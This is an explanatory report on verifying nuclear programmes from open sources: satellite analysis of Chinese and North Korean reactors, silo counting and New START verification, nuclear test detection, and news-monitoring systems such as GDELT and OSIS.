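In southern China in late December, the sun climbs no higher than about 40 degrees above the horizon, so a 50 m stack casts a shadow at least 60 m long. In an image with 0.5 m pixels, that shadow is at least 120 pixels long, although the stack itself may be only a few pixels wide.

Analysts then build a baseline from older images and written sources, recording what stood at the site before, how it looks in each season, and how much traffic is normal. *Major Development* (2013), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, identified a probable fuel plant at Yongbyon inside a building that had fallen into disuse in the 1980s. The building's history mattered because a renovation looks minor to an analyst who does not know what the building was once used for.

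Analysts then look for changes from that baseline. The best time to look is during construction, before a roof hides the foundations, thick walls and large vessels. When a free image shows a change, analysts may order a sharper one, a practice called tipping and cueing. They then compare the layout and dimensions with those of known plants. In 2025, for example, the IAEA judged that a new building at Yongbyon resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang (The Korea Daily, *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*). The agency did not identify the building as an enrichment plant until August 2026, after comparing satellite images with state-media photographs of Kim Jong Un inside it (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

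Finally, the analyst has to state how certain the conclusion is and what else could explain the evidence. Pabian uses "suspect" for low confidence, "possible" for medium and "probable" for higher, and warns that readers will take a conclusion without such a word as certain. He describes the reasoning as a search for the best explanation, which is only as good as the list of explanations considered. The list is more useful if it includes the evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. For example, if a building might be either a reactor or a boiler house, the next image should cover the place where coal would arrive.

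### Working through a site: the CFR-600

*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec 2025) follows a similar procedure at one site from start to finish. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization in Washington, published the guide in December 2025. The site is the CFR-600, a pair of 600-megawatt reactors on the coast of Fujian province in China. They are fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume, so other governments want to know whether they are running. China began building the first in 2017 and the second in 2020.

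Krawec read about the design before examining the images. The CFR-600's coolant is liquid sodium, which reacts violently with air and water, so operators keep it under argon, an inert gas. Seawater provides the final cooling. Krawec therefore expected to see argon equipment and a seawater outlet, but no cooling ponds. She chose two cloud-free color images with a resolution of 0.5 m. One was from late 2022, when the second reactor was still open to view, and the other was from 2025, to show its current state.

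| Expected from the design | Visible in the images | Krawec's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Domed concrete building, 40–50 m long, near the center of the site | Central building whose curved shadow reveals a dome | Reactor building |
| Argon supply | Four thin, evenly spaced cylinders with metal tops | Could be argon towers |
| Fuel-handling building | Several buildings attached to the reactor or close by | At least one is likely for fuel |
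| Turbine hall | Large building joined to the reactor by a corridor | Likely turbine hall; may also hold the steam generators |
| Seawater intake | Long-running construction at the shore | Possible intake |
| Seawater outlet | Water flowing into the sea in May 2025 | Discharge |

The strongest evidence is an image from September 30, 2022, showing the outline of the reactor vessel inside the unfinished second building. Krawec concluded that the site matched a sodium-cooled fast breeder and that at least one reactor was operating in 2025. The first conclusion is well supported, but she knew what the site was before she began, so her exercise does not show how often an analyst without that knowledge would be right.

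Krawec's second conclusion rests mainly on the flowing water. She thinks steam is not a useful sign, because the reactor's stack releases hot inert gas, which seldom forms a visible cloud, so a clear stack does not mean that the reactor is off. But in October 2023 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, reported steam coming from a ventilation stack at the site and concluded that the reactor was ready to start. If Krawec is right about the design, that steam needs another explanation. The water is better evidence, but it shows only that pumps are running, and engineers also run pumps during tests. In support of her conclusion, Krawec also cites a 2023 report that the first reactor had already started.

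Neither sign shows what China will do with the plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* names the CFR-600 as one of the two most likely sources of new plutonium for Chinese weapons, but stresses that outsiders know little about how much plutonium China already has or needs.

### Telling whether a plant is running

North Korea has admitted no IAEA inspectors since 2009, so outsiders have had to judge from a distance whether the plants at Yongbyon are operating. The main source of its plutonium is the 5 MWe reactor, which generates 5 megawatts of electricity and about 25 megawatts of heat. When the reactor runs, it discharges warm water into the Kuryong River, and steam rises from the turbine hall. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), one of a series of reports with that title, inferred from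 the return of full discharge that the reactor had restarted after a three-month stop.

A boiler house next to the reprocessing plant supplies it with steam, and steady smoke from the boilers suggests that a campaign to extract plutonium is under way. In early 2025 the smoke was only occasional, and 38 North concluded that there was no campaign. By November 38 North thought there had probably been one over the summer.

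Snow melts first on warm roofs, so a fresh snowfall also briefly shows which buildings are heated. 38 North found melted snow in March 2025 at the uranium enrichment plant and throughout the conversion complex, and took it as a sign of activity. It is a fairly weak sign, since workers also heat buildings for their own comfort.

Thermal images can help show whether a nuclear facility is operating, but they are not conclusive. CSIS Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at a Washington think tank, compared 29 Landsat thermal images from January 2022 to March 2024 with what others had reported about each plant. Strong heat often coincided with periods when the reactors were known to be running. At other facilities, the project found only weak heat, or none it could distinguish, in some months when activity had been reported. It warned that the valley's shape and the roofing could hide or exaggerate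 a signal. The reports it used for comparison were also uncertain, because outsiders had inferred much of the "known" status from satellite images.

In December 2025, a Landsat thermal image showed the 5 MWe reactor building at Yongbyon as colder than its surroundings, even though the reactor's discharge was melting ice on the river. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* notes that North Korea had replaced the building's walls and roof. An analyst with only the thermal image might have concluded that the reactor was shut down.

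### The Stanford study of heat and water

The second reactor at Yongbyon, the Experimental Light Water Reactor, is a harder case. North Korea had finished its exterior by 2013, but a large and steady outflow of water began only in October 2023. In the summer of 2023, the British company SatVu had launched HotSat-1, which took much sharper thermal images than Landsat. A Stanford team of professional image analysts and students used it to test whether thermal images added anything to optical ones and other open sources. The team also wanted to prepare for automated analysis, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

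*North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (Park and Puccioni, 2024) gives the detailed results. It compares thermal images from October 28, November 23 and December 6, 2023 with optical images taken between October 2023 and January 2024, using the neighboring 5 MWe reactor as a rough control.

| Sign | 5 MWe reactor | Light water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Warm discharge | Yes | Yes, warmer and larger |
| Steam from turbine hall | Yes | None observed |
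| Heat from reactor building | Strong | Weak |
| Heat from turbine hall | Strong | Weak |

The signs were all consistent for the 5 MWe reactor but not for the light water reactor. The light water reactor was designed to produce four times as much heat, yet its dome and turbine hall looked cool, and the only warm spot on land seemed to be the electrical switchyard.

Park and Puccioni offered two explanations. Engineers might have been testing the cooling system with heat from a temporary oil heater, and the switchyard could have been warm because it was drawing power from the grid for the tests. Or the reactor might have been running at low power, as new reactors normally do for six months to a year. Differences between the two reactors also make their heat hard to compare. The light water reactor has a containment wall about 0.9 m thick, which the older 5 MWe reactor lacks, though Park and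 Puccioni doubted that the wall could hide most of the heat. The light water reactor is also downstream and may draw in water that the older reactor has already warmed, which would make its own discharge look hotter.

The study could not establish whether a chain reaction had begun, and it could not confirm where the pipes led, since no outsider had inspected the cooling system. It also covered too few dates to measure how often the method gives the right answer. The closest dated pair of thermal and optical images in the article was taken 11 days apart. Stanford's announcement of an April 2024 seminar on the work nevertheless described the reactor as "now likely operational", a stronger claim than the article made. *Use case* (2024), published by SatVu, which sells the images, reported thermal activity at both reactors without mentioning how weak it was at one of them. HotSat-1 failed after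 six months in orbit, before the team could see whether the dome warmed up. Its successor, HotSat-2, began returning images in 2026.

Later observations did not quickly settle the argument. The outflow stopped in mid-March 2024 and resumed by late April. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2024) attributed this to testing, a view 38 North still held in November 2025, while others date the start of operation to October 2023. The IAEA considered the reactor shut from August 2025, and *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) found a lack of discharge consistent with this. But Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase* reported discharge near both reactors in December 2025 and March 2026, before the restart that the IAEA places in late April, though it allowed that the discharge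 could have come from test runs. Water from the outlet is good evidence of work on the reactor, but much weaker evidence that the reactor is producing plutonium.

### Estimating output

If a reactor is running, analysts can estimate how much plutonium it makes, because each unit of energy corresponds to a fairly predictable amount:

plutonium ≈ thermal power × days at full power × yield per megawatt-day

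A reactor like the 5 MWe one yields roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. If it runs at 25 megawatts for 270 days a year, it makes 25 × 270 × 0.9 grams, or about 6 kg, which agrees with Park and Puccioni's figure of up to 6 kg a year. For the light water reactor, they cite an estimate by the physicist David Albright, who assumed 100 megawatts for 70 to 80 percent of the year, a yield of 0.85 grams per megawatt-day and a loss of 10 percent. These assumptions give roughly 20 kg a year.

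Satellites help most with counting the days a reactor runs. With a clear image every three days, an analyst would misdate a start or stop by three days at most, about 1 percent of a 270-day run. The gaps were far more serious in earlier decades, when images were scarce. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) attributes most of the uncertainty about North Korea's plutonium to doubt about how complete the record of reactor power was. Power is still hard to observe, because a thermal image shows the surface temperature of the discharged water but not its flow rate. This matters because a reactor at half power makes only half as much plutonium.

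The pattern of a reactor's stops also gives a clue to its purpose. Plutonium for weapons comes from fuel that has spent only a short time in the reactor, because unwanted isotopes build up later, so making it requires more frequent stops to refuel. In *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea*, Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues (2025) combined a model of the reactor's core with images of its water outlets. They found that the reactor could make up to 20 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, but only with very fast refueling. Open Nuclear Network, where one of the authors works, considers up to 15 kg a year more realistic because satellites have observed stops lasting several weeks.

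Even the lower figure, 20 kg, depends on details that satellite images have not shown. It assumes fuel enriched to 1.75 percent or less, but the reactor reportedly uses fuel averaging 3.5 percent, according to *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024). North Korea could also use the reactor to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear weapons, or to generate electricity.

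Analysts can learn even less about enrichment plants from overhead images. They can measure the floor area and estimate how many centrifuges would fit, but they cannot tell how many are installed, how well they work or what they produce. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) concluded that images alone could not show whether the plant at Yongbyon was making low or highly enriched uranium. The photographs of Kim's visit in 2026 helped somewhat. According to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026), they showed cascades on both floors of the new building, which has room for up to 28 cascades.

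VERTIC, a verification research group in London, then estimated the capacity of all North Korea's known enrichment plants at 90,900 separative work units a year, a measure of the effort needed to separate isotopes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that this would be enough to produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. The same centrifuges, connected differently, could make around 20 tons of reactor fuel enriched to 3.5 percent a year, and the building would look the same from above.

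The supply of uranium provides a rough check on such figures. Making 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes about 70 tons of natural uranium, most of the 90 tons that Ewing and colleagues estimated Pyongsan could produce in a year. North Korea would then have little left for its reactors unless it had stockpiles or other mines. The 90-ton estimate may be out of date, because the IAEA found signs of expanded mining and milling there, according to a summary of its 2026 report by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

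Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in April 2026 that it was "not easy to calculate" any increase in production without visiting the site (Euronews, 2026). Inspectors inside an enrichment plant can measure the enrichment level directly, using instruments on the pipes that carry the gas.

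## Counting missile launchers and watching nuclear test sites

Launchers for long-range missiles are easier to count from orbit than centrifuges, because silos and submarines are large and few civilian objects look like them. But the United States and Russia also agreed to limit warheads, which are hidden inside the missiles. Their last arms control treaty, New START, therefore relied on inspectors as well as satellites.

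### New START and its end

New START entered into force in February 2011. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the limits for each side: 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. A launcher counted as deployed if it had a missile in it. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it carried.

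Twice a year the two countries exchanged data on their forces, and in between they notified each other of changes. Every missile, launcher and bomber had a unique identifier. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at operating bases. At these bases, the inspectors chose a missile and the host exposed its front section but covered the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the total with the number the host had declared. If the host said an object was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector. They had no right to enter the stores where each side kept its other warheads.

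Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States began withholding its data in response. Both governments said they would stay within the limits.

The United States' ability to verify compliance after that is a useful measure of what satellites can do without inspectors. In January 2025 the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But according to NTI, the department stated in three consecutive annual reports that it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring could detect significant violations, particularly of the launcher limits, for at least two years after the last inspection. That goes somewhat beyond the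 evidence. As far as anyone knows, Russia did not try to cheat on a large scale, so the United States' ability to detect such cheating was not tested. The United States also had intercepted signals and years of earlier inspection data to work from.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep its limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Axios reported that negotiators had discussed a six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

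No agreed limit has replaced the treaty. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

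### The discovery of China's silo fields

Silos are the easiest launchers to find because building one requires digging a very large hole. A silo for the American Minuteman missile is about 24.4 m deep and 7.6 m across, so digging each one removed roughly 1,100 cubic meters of earth. Builders also need heavy equipment and usually work far from cities. Silo designs differ little between countries, so an analyst who knows American or Russian silos has a good idea of what a Chinese one will look like.

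Over about six weeks in the summer of 2021, outside researchers reported three Chinese missile silo fields. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute in California found the first, near Yumen in Gansu province, and the Washington Post reported it on June 30. On July 26 Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second, near Hami in Xinjiang. On August 12 Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, described a third, near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia.

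The researchers worked from commercial satellite images, including Planet's. Near Yumen they counted about 120 almost identical construction sites, and the layout near Hami had room for about 110. The sites formed a grid with roughly 3 km between neighbors, which makes sense for silos because one warhead should not be able to destroy two of them. Inflatable covers hid many of the holes from cameras, but they also made the fields easier to recognize, because China had used similar covers at its Jilantai training area, where Kristensen had reported a new silo in 2019.

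Construction at Hami had begun in about March 2021, so the researchers found the field within five months. Morić and Korda (Korda had helped find the field) think the US government probably already knew about many of the new silos. They conclude that silo construction is extremely hard to hide, whether the project is large or small. The evidence for this is good for large fields in open desert but weaker for small projects, because nobody can count the silos that analysts have missed.

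China could also leave some silos empty, so counting silos doesn't show how many missiles it has. NTI reports that the US Defense Department put China's whole warhead stockpile in the low 600s, nearly three times its size in 2020. An estimate like that needs information about warheads and weapon material as well as silos.

### Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers

Countries usually assemble their other launchers in a few specialized buildings at well-known locations, so analysts can watch what comes out. The launchers then move around, which makes them harder to count than silos.

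Mobile missile launchers are long trucks that analysts can tell apart by their dimensions and the number and arrangement of their axles. At their bases they usually stand in shelters, and on patrol they may be anywhere within a large area. Even inspectors had trouble counting them, because New START gave the host country an hour after an inspection was announced to lock down the base, and American inspectors saw Russian launchers leave in that time.

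Submarines are too large to miss in port, but an image of the port does not show how many are at sea. Analysts have to work out the total from repeated images of all the bases. Some submarines also shelter in tunnels cut into the coast. Morić and Korda propose that countries announce when a submarine is about to leave such a tunnel and let satellites photograph it.

Bombers parked outdoors are easy to count, but it can be difficult to tell which ones fall under a treaty's limits. A B-52 that can carry nuclear weapons has a fin about 30 cm long on each side of its fuselage, and a converted, non-nuclear B-52 does not. That fin is one pixel long in the best commercial images, though a sharper image or a long shadow might reveal it.

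Satellites have also long helped confirm that a country has destroyed its launchers. Under New START, a country that eliminated a bomber cut up the fuselage and left the pieces in the open for at least 60 days. To eliminate a silo, it removed the door and dug out or filled the hole.

### Verification with satellites and no inspectors

Exposing the wreckage is an example of what Morić and Korda call cooperative technical means. These measures require a state to help the other side's satellites, which goes further than the older non-interference rule against obstructing them. Their 2025 proposal would use such measures to keep New START's limits without on-site inspectors, at least at first. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal political commitment, and China and others could join. Morić and Korda cite the 1979 SALT II treaty as a precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but both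 sides observed it until 1986 while relying mainly on satellites and other intelligence.

Each side would first reaffirm the limits, resume the data exchanges and notifications, and promise not to interfere with satellites. A joint commission would handle disputes. The data matter because checking a list of bases is much easier than searching a continent. If Russia declares 40 loaded silos at one base, for example, every image of that base could show an error in the declaration.

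Next, each side would open silo doors on request. The inspecting side would choose a silo and give a time window, and the host would open the door as the satellite passed. Submarine crews would do the same with their missile hatches. A yearly limit on requests would keep them from disrupting the bases too much.

Commercial satellites may not be able to show whether an open silo holds a missile. In one image of a submarine with its hatches open, taken at a resolution of 30 cm, Morić and Korda could not determine whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective water seals. To see any of the floor of a silo 24.4 m deep and 7.6 m wide, a satellite has to be within about 17 degrees of directly overhead. The sun never climbs that high over Russia's silos, so the bottom stays in shadow. Morić and Korda suggest that the host country could light the interior, paint the tip of the missile a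 bright color, or put a radar reflector in an empty silo. They think government satellites with a resolution of 10 cm could probably show whether a silo holds a missile in good weather, although an inflatable decoy might still look like a real missile.

Satellites could also watch for a host loading missiles between these inspections. Optical images can show an open silo door at a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 m, and support vehicles at 2.5 to 4.5 m. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that loading an SS-18, a Russian silo-based missile, takes about 12 hours, so satellites have to take images more often than that. At the average intervals in Morić's simulation of the 2021 satellites, there would be about two optical passes and six radar passes during the loading.

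The optical passes may be useless, however. In late December, nights at the latitude of Russia's Orenburg silos last about 16 hours, long enough to load a missile in the dark. Monitoring would then depend on radar images of cranes and large vehicles. The host could claim that a crane was there for maintenance, but an unusual number of such visits would itself look suspicious, according to the paper.

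Mobile launchers, like bombers, would carry painted codes large enough to read in optical satellite images. Each letter would have to be at least five pixels high, or about 1.5 m in an image with 30 cm pixels. Letters that size fit easily on a bomber's wing but may be awkward on a truck, so launchers could instead carry a simple mark assigned to their base. The host could cover the mark when the launcher went on patrol. Such marks would let observers count the launchers at a base but not identify each one.

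The last and most ambitious step is counting the warheads on a missile. The inspecting side would pick a missile and a time, and the host would take off the missile's nose and leave the re-entry vehicles in view of the satellite. A re-entry vehicle is roughly half a meter wide at the base, which is about two pixels in the best commercial images and five in images with 10 cm resolution. The count would probably depend on secret government satellites, so states would lose one advantage that Morić and Korda claim for commercial images, the ability to publish them as evidence. The parties could instead agree on a counting rule that assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. This would be much simpler, but it would not reveal whether a missile carried more than its assigned number.

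### Decoys, stored warheads and the problem of scale

Satellite images cannot show whether a re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead or is a decoy, so counting the re-entry vehicles on a missile gives only an upper limit on its number of warheads. This possible overcount is a less serious problem than warheads hidden elsewhere, because a host country gains little by making its arsenal look bigger than it is.

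Stored warheads are much easier to hide than missiles. So are non-strategic weapons, which have shorter ranges and which New START did not cover. Morić and Korda use estimates of about 200 non-strategic nuclear weapons for the United States and between 1,000 and 2,000 for Russia. Russia says it keeps these weapons in central stores, but many regional stores are close to the units that would fire them.

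For these weapons, the paper proposes eventually bringing back some inspectors, who would visit sites that the host had declared empty. Satellites would then watch those sites for new construction. At sites that did store warheads, the host would have to announce any movement of large vehicles. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would force the host to bring in heavy equipment before removing a weapon, and radar could look for tracks on the roads. The paper accepts that satellites cannot regularly catch a convoy on the move, and that a few weapons could leave unnoticed.

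They reply that small-scale cheating does not matter very much and large-scale cheating is hard to hide. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a country secretly adds two warheads to each missile it alters, and observers have a 10 percent chance of recognizing each operation as cheating. Adding ten warheads takes five operations, which gives a 1 − 0.9⁵ or 41 percent chance of discovery. Adding a hundred takes 50 operations, which raises the chance above 99 percent. But this assumes that the chance of discovery is independent for each operation, and observers who accept a false story about maintenance once may well accept it 50 times.

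Morić and Korda write at one point that satellites could provide the same degree of transparency as New START. Elsewhere, they accept that satellites would be less likely to detect a violation at first, though they might approach the older methods as observers learned each base's routine. The second position is easier to defend, because the State Department could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit once inspections had stopped.

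Other experts would still use inspectors to check warheads. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) propose that Russia and the United States open two to five pairs of empty or supposedly empty warhead stores to each other. Inspectors would have up to 12 hours in each store, could ask the host to open any warhead container, and could check covered objects with radiation detectors. Satellites cannot provide this evidence. But the two governments would have to agree on each site, so a host could refuse to open a store it did not want to show.

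*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for UNIDIR, by contrast describes verification with no agreement. A state would demonstrate its own restraint by releasing data and making its activities easy to monitor. It could start immediately, without waiting for its rivals. But because the state chooses what to show, it can prove that its statements are correct more easily than it can prove that they are complete.

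An agreement limited to what satellites can count would also leave out much of what Washington wants from the next treaty. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said in February 2026 that Russia's lead in tactical (non-strategic) weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, according to Liang. Satellites monitor these weapons least well.

### Detecting nuclear tests

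Analysts detect nuclear tests mainly with instruments on the ground and use satellites to help interpret the readings. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The CTBTO, the organization in Vienna set up to verify the treaty, already runs a worldwide network of more than 300 stations that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material.

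An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more shear waves. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. The CTBTO's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026).

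Satellites can show preparations for a nuclear test, which seismometers cannot. States test underground either in a horizontal tunnel, usually dug into a mountain, or at the bottom of a vertical shaft. Digging a tunnel 4 m wide, 4 m high and 500 m long produces 8,000 cubic meters of rock, which forms a growing heap outside the entrance. Shafts need drilling rigs. Analysts also look for new roads, buildings and power lines, and later for instrument trailers and cables. A finished tunnel, however, can stand ready for years with little activity outside.

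### The mountain that moved

Satellite radar measured how far the ground moved in North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test, on September 3, 2017. In a 2018 *Science* paper, Teng Wang and colleagues compared images of the Punggye-ri test site that the German satellite TerraSAR-X took before and after the test. Parts of the mountain had moved sideways by up to 3.5 m, and the ground had sunk by about 0.5 m.

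Wang and colleagues matched small patches of the images from before the explosion with the same patches in the images from after it, and measured how far each had shifted. They combined views from different directions to work out the movement in three dimensions. Ordinary radar interferometry could not have measured this movement. The phase repeats every 1.55 cm, so 3.5 m is more than 220 full cycles, and the explosion had disturbed the surface too much for analysts to count them.

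They then modeled the radar results together with seismic records and estimated that the explosion was about 450 m below the summit, with a yield of roughly 190,000 tons of TNT. In their model, the blast first pushed the mountain outward, then the cavity collapsed and the broken rock settled. Yield estimates from seismic waves alone depend heavily on the depth of the explosion, so an independent measurement of the ground's movement is useful.

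But this explosion was enormous, and seismometers worldwide had already recorded it. If ground movement shrinks in proportion to yield, a 500-ton test at the same depth would shift the surface by about 9 mm, and a 5-ton test by less than a tenth of a millimeter. This scaling is crude, but it suggests that radar might confirm a test near the network's threshold if the ground is stable, and would miss one far below it.

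### Four test sites in 2023 and 2024

Open Nuclear Network, a research organization in Vienna, used commercial satellite images and other open sources to monitor four test sites from July 2023 to March 2024. It summarized the results in *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*.

| Site | Activity in the images | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Punggye-ri, North Korea | Maintenance; a few vehicles and people; minor activity at one restored tunnel | Probably on standby |
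| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | Maintenance and modernization; at least six tunnels that looked usable from outside | Consistent with Russia's stated aim of staying ready to test |
| Nevada, United States | Maintenance and modernization | Consistent with stated American policy |
| Lop Nur, China | A new tunnel, vertical drilling, possible digging for another underground facility | China wants to keep some readiness; exact purpose unclear |

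The researchers found no sign that any of the four countries was about to test. That is only mildly reassuring for Punggye-ri, because they also thought North Korea might need to do little more before a test. They could compare the images of Nevada and Novaya Zemlya with the governments' public statements. That is a weak check if a government is lying, but it narrows the list of likely explanations. They had less information to work with for Lop Nur.

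Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst at the company AllSource Analysis, is more definite and considers two recently dug shafts at Lop Nur "most likely" to be for tests that produce a nuclear yield, according to *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*. The images show that China has been digging at the site, but the purpose is disputed.

### Why very small tests escape detection

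Open Nuclear Network could not rule out very small nuclear experiments at any of the four sites. The test ban allows subcritical experiments because the plutonium, which is compressed with chemical explosives, does not sustain a chain reaction. It prohibits even very small supercritical experiments, in which the chain reaction sustains itself for a moment. Both kinds can take place in the same tunnel, with much the same equipment outside. Satellite images cannot show the difference because it lies in what happens to a small amount of plutonium underground.

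A state can also make a larger test look small by setting off the bomb in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The pressure spreads over the cavity's walls and sends much weaker waves into the rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarizes a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that the best result on record, in salt, had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The Academy expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur. Digging a large cavity produces a lot of waste rock, which satellites might notice, but the waste rock does not show the cavity's shape.

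The instruments can establish little at this scale, as a dispute over an alleged Chinese nuclear test on June 22, 2020 shows. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test that day and of trying to hide its testing through decoupling. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that American officials cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded at a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from Lop Nur. China called the accusation groundless.

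For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula of this kind:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT. If decoupling had reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been 100 to 200 tons. But this calculation assumes there was an explosion, which is disputed.

The CTBTO's network recorded two very small events that morning, 12 seconds apart, and Floyd gave coordinates that put them about 60 km from each other. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, points out that both are more than 100 km from the Lop Nur test site. This distance does not refute the American claim, because such weak signals are hard to locate. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the region. The signal had strong compressional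 waves, as an explosion would, but NORSAR noted that an earthquake can look similar when the data come mainly from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. An analyst looking for a tunnel or shaft in satellite images would have to search thousands of square kilometers.

At sites where they have records of past tests, seismologists may be able to detect explosions of a few tons or less by comparing new signals with those records, according to experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whom Liang cites. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled test, Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear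 Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

How much a missed test matters depends on its size. The 2012 study found that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs. The treaty provides further measures, including on-site inspections, for explosions too small for the network to identify, but states cannot use these measures until the treaty enters into force.

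## How news and other open sources are monitored

Satellites and seismometers can show that something has happened at a place, but they seldom show who ordered it or why, and analysts first need a reason to look there. News reports, scientific papers, trade records and other published material can help with both problems, although hardly any of what appears on a given day is relevant. In *Open Source Analysis*, a paper on finding undeclared nuclear sites, Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi (2018) point out that analysts have to filter large amounts of material to assemble sparse and incomplete information, some of which may be deliberately deceptive.

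Software therefore does most of the reading. Most monitoring systems collect articles from a list of sources, remove duplicates, translate, discard what looks irrelevant, pick out names and places, group the articles into stories and rank the stories for an analyst. If the software drops an article early, the analyst will probably never learn that it existed.

### Three systems compared

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, runs the Europe Media Monitor. The monitor covers more than 20,000 websites and processes about 500,000 pages a day in 80 languages, according to the centre's web page *Europe Media Monitor*. Its summary of world news sorts stories by thousands of criteria and refreshes every ten minutes, according to the Africa Knowledge Platform's *Europe Media Monitor News*. European institutions use the monitor to follow subjects such as natural disasters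 and health threats.

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, is a free public database that turns news into coded events. The GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold* gives the example of a sentence in which the United States criticizes Russia for sending troops to Crimea, where a clash with the soldiers has injured ten civilians. GDELT records three events from it: the criticism, the deployment and the violence against civilians. By February 2016, a year after the current version began, the database held 326 million mentions of 103 million distinct events, according to the GDELT Project's *The Datasets of GDELT as of February 2016* (2016). The event categories run from riots to diplomatic exchanges, so a report that a province has opened a uranium mill probably fits none of them well. GDELT's separate index of the people, organizations, places and themes in each article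 would be more useful for finding such a report.

The IAEA built its Open Source Information System (OSIS) for safeguards. The agency began collecting open sources in the mid-1990s, and at first its staff searched the internet by hand, saved pages as PDFs and uploaded them with scripts (Skoeld 2018, *OSIS 2.0*). A new version in 2018 automated much of the collecting and formatting, but analysts still decide whether an item is relevant, how to classify it and who should receive it.

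| | Europe Media Monitor | GDELT | OSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | More than 20,000 websites | Print, broadcast and web news from almost every country | News, scientific papers, government records, trade databases and more |
| Languages | 80 | More than 100, of which it translates 65 by machine | Many, partly through regional collection centers |
| Volume | About 500,000 pages a day | About 103 million distinct events in the year to February 2016 | In 2009, thousands of items filtered and hundreds reviewed a day |
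| Updates | Every 10 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Continuous collection |
| Output | Sorted and labeled articles | Coded events and an index | A library of items that analysts have checked |

OSIS handles far less material than the other two, but it is the only one where a specialist judges each item that goes into the library. GDELT's records are convenient for statistics because anyone can count them, but they are less useful for establishing whether a particular building exists.

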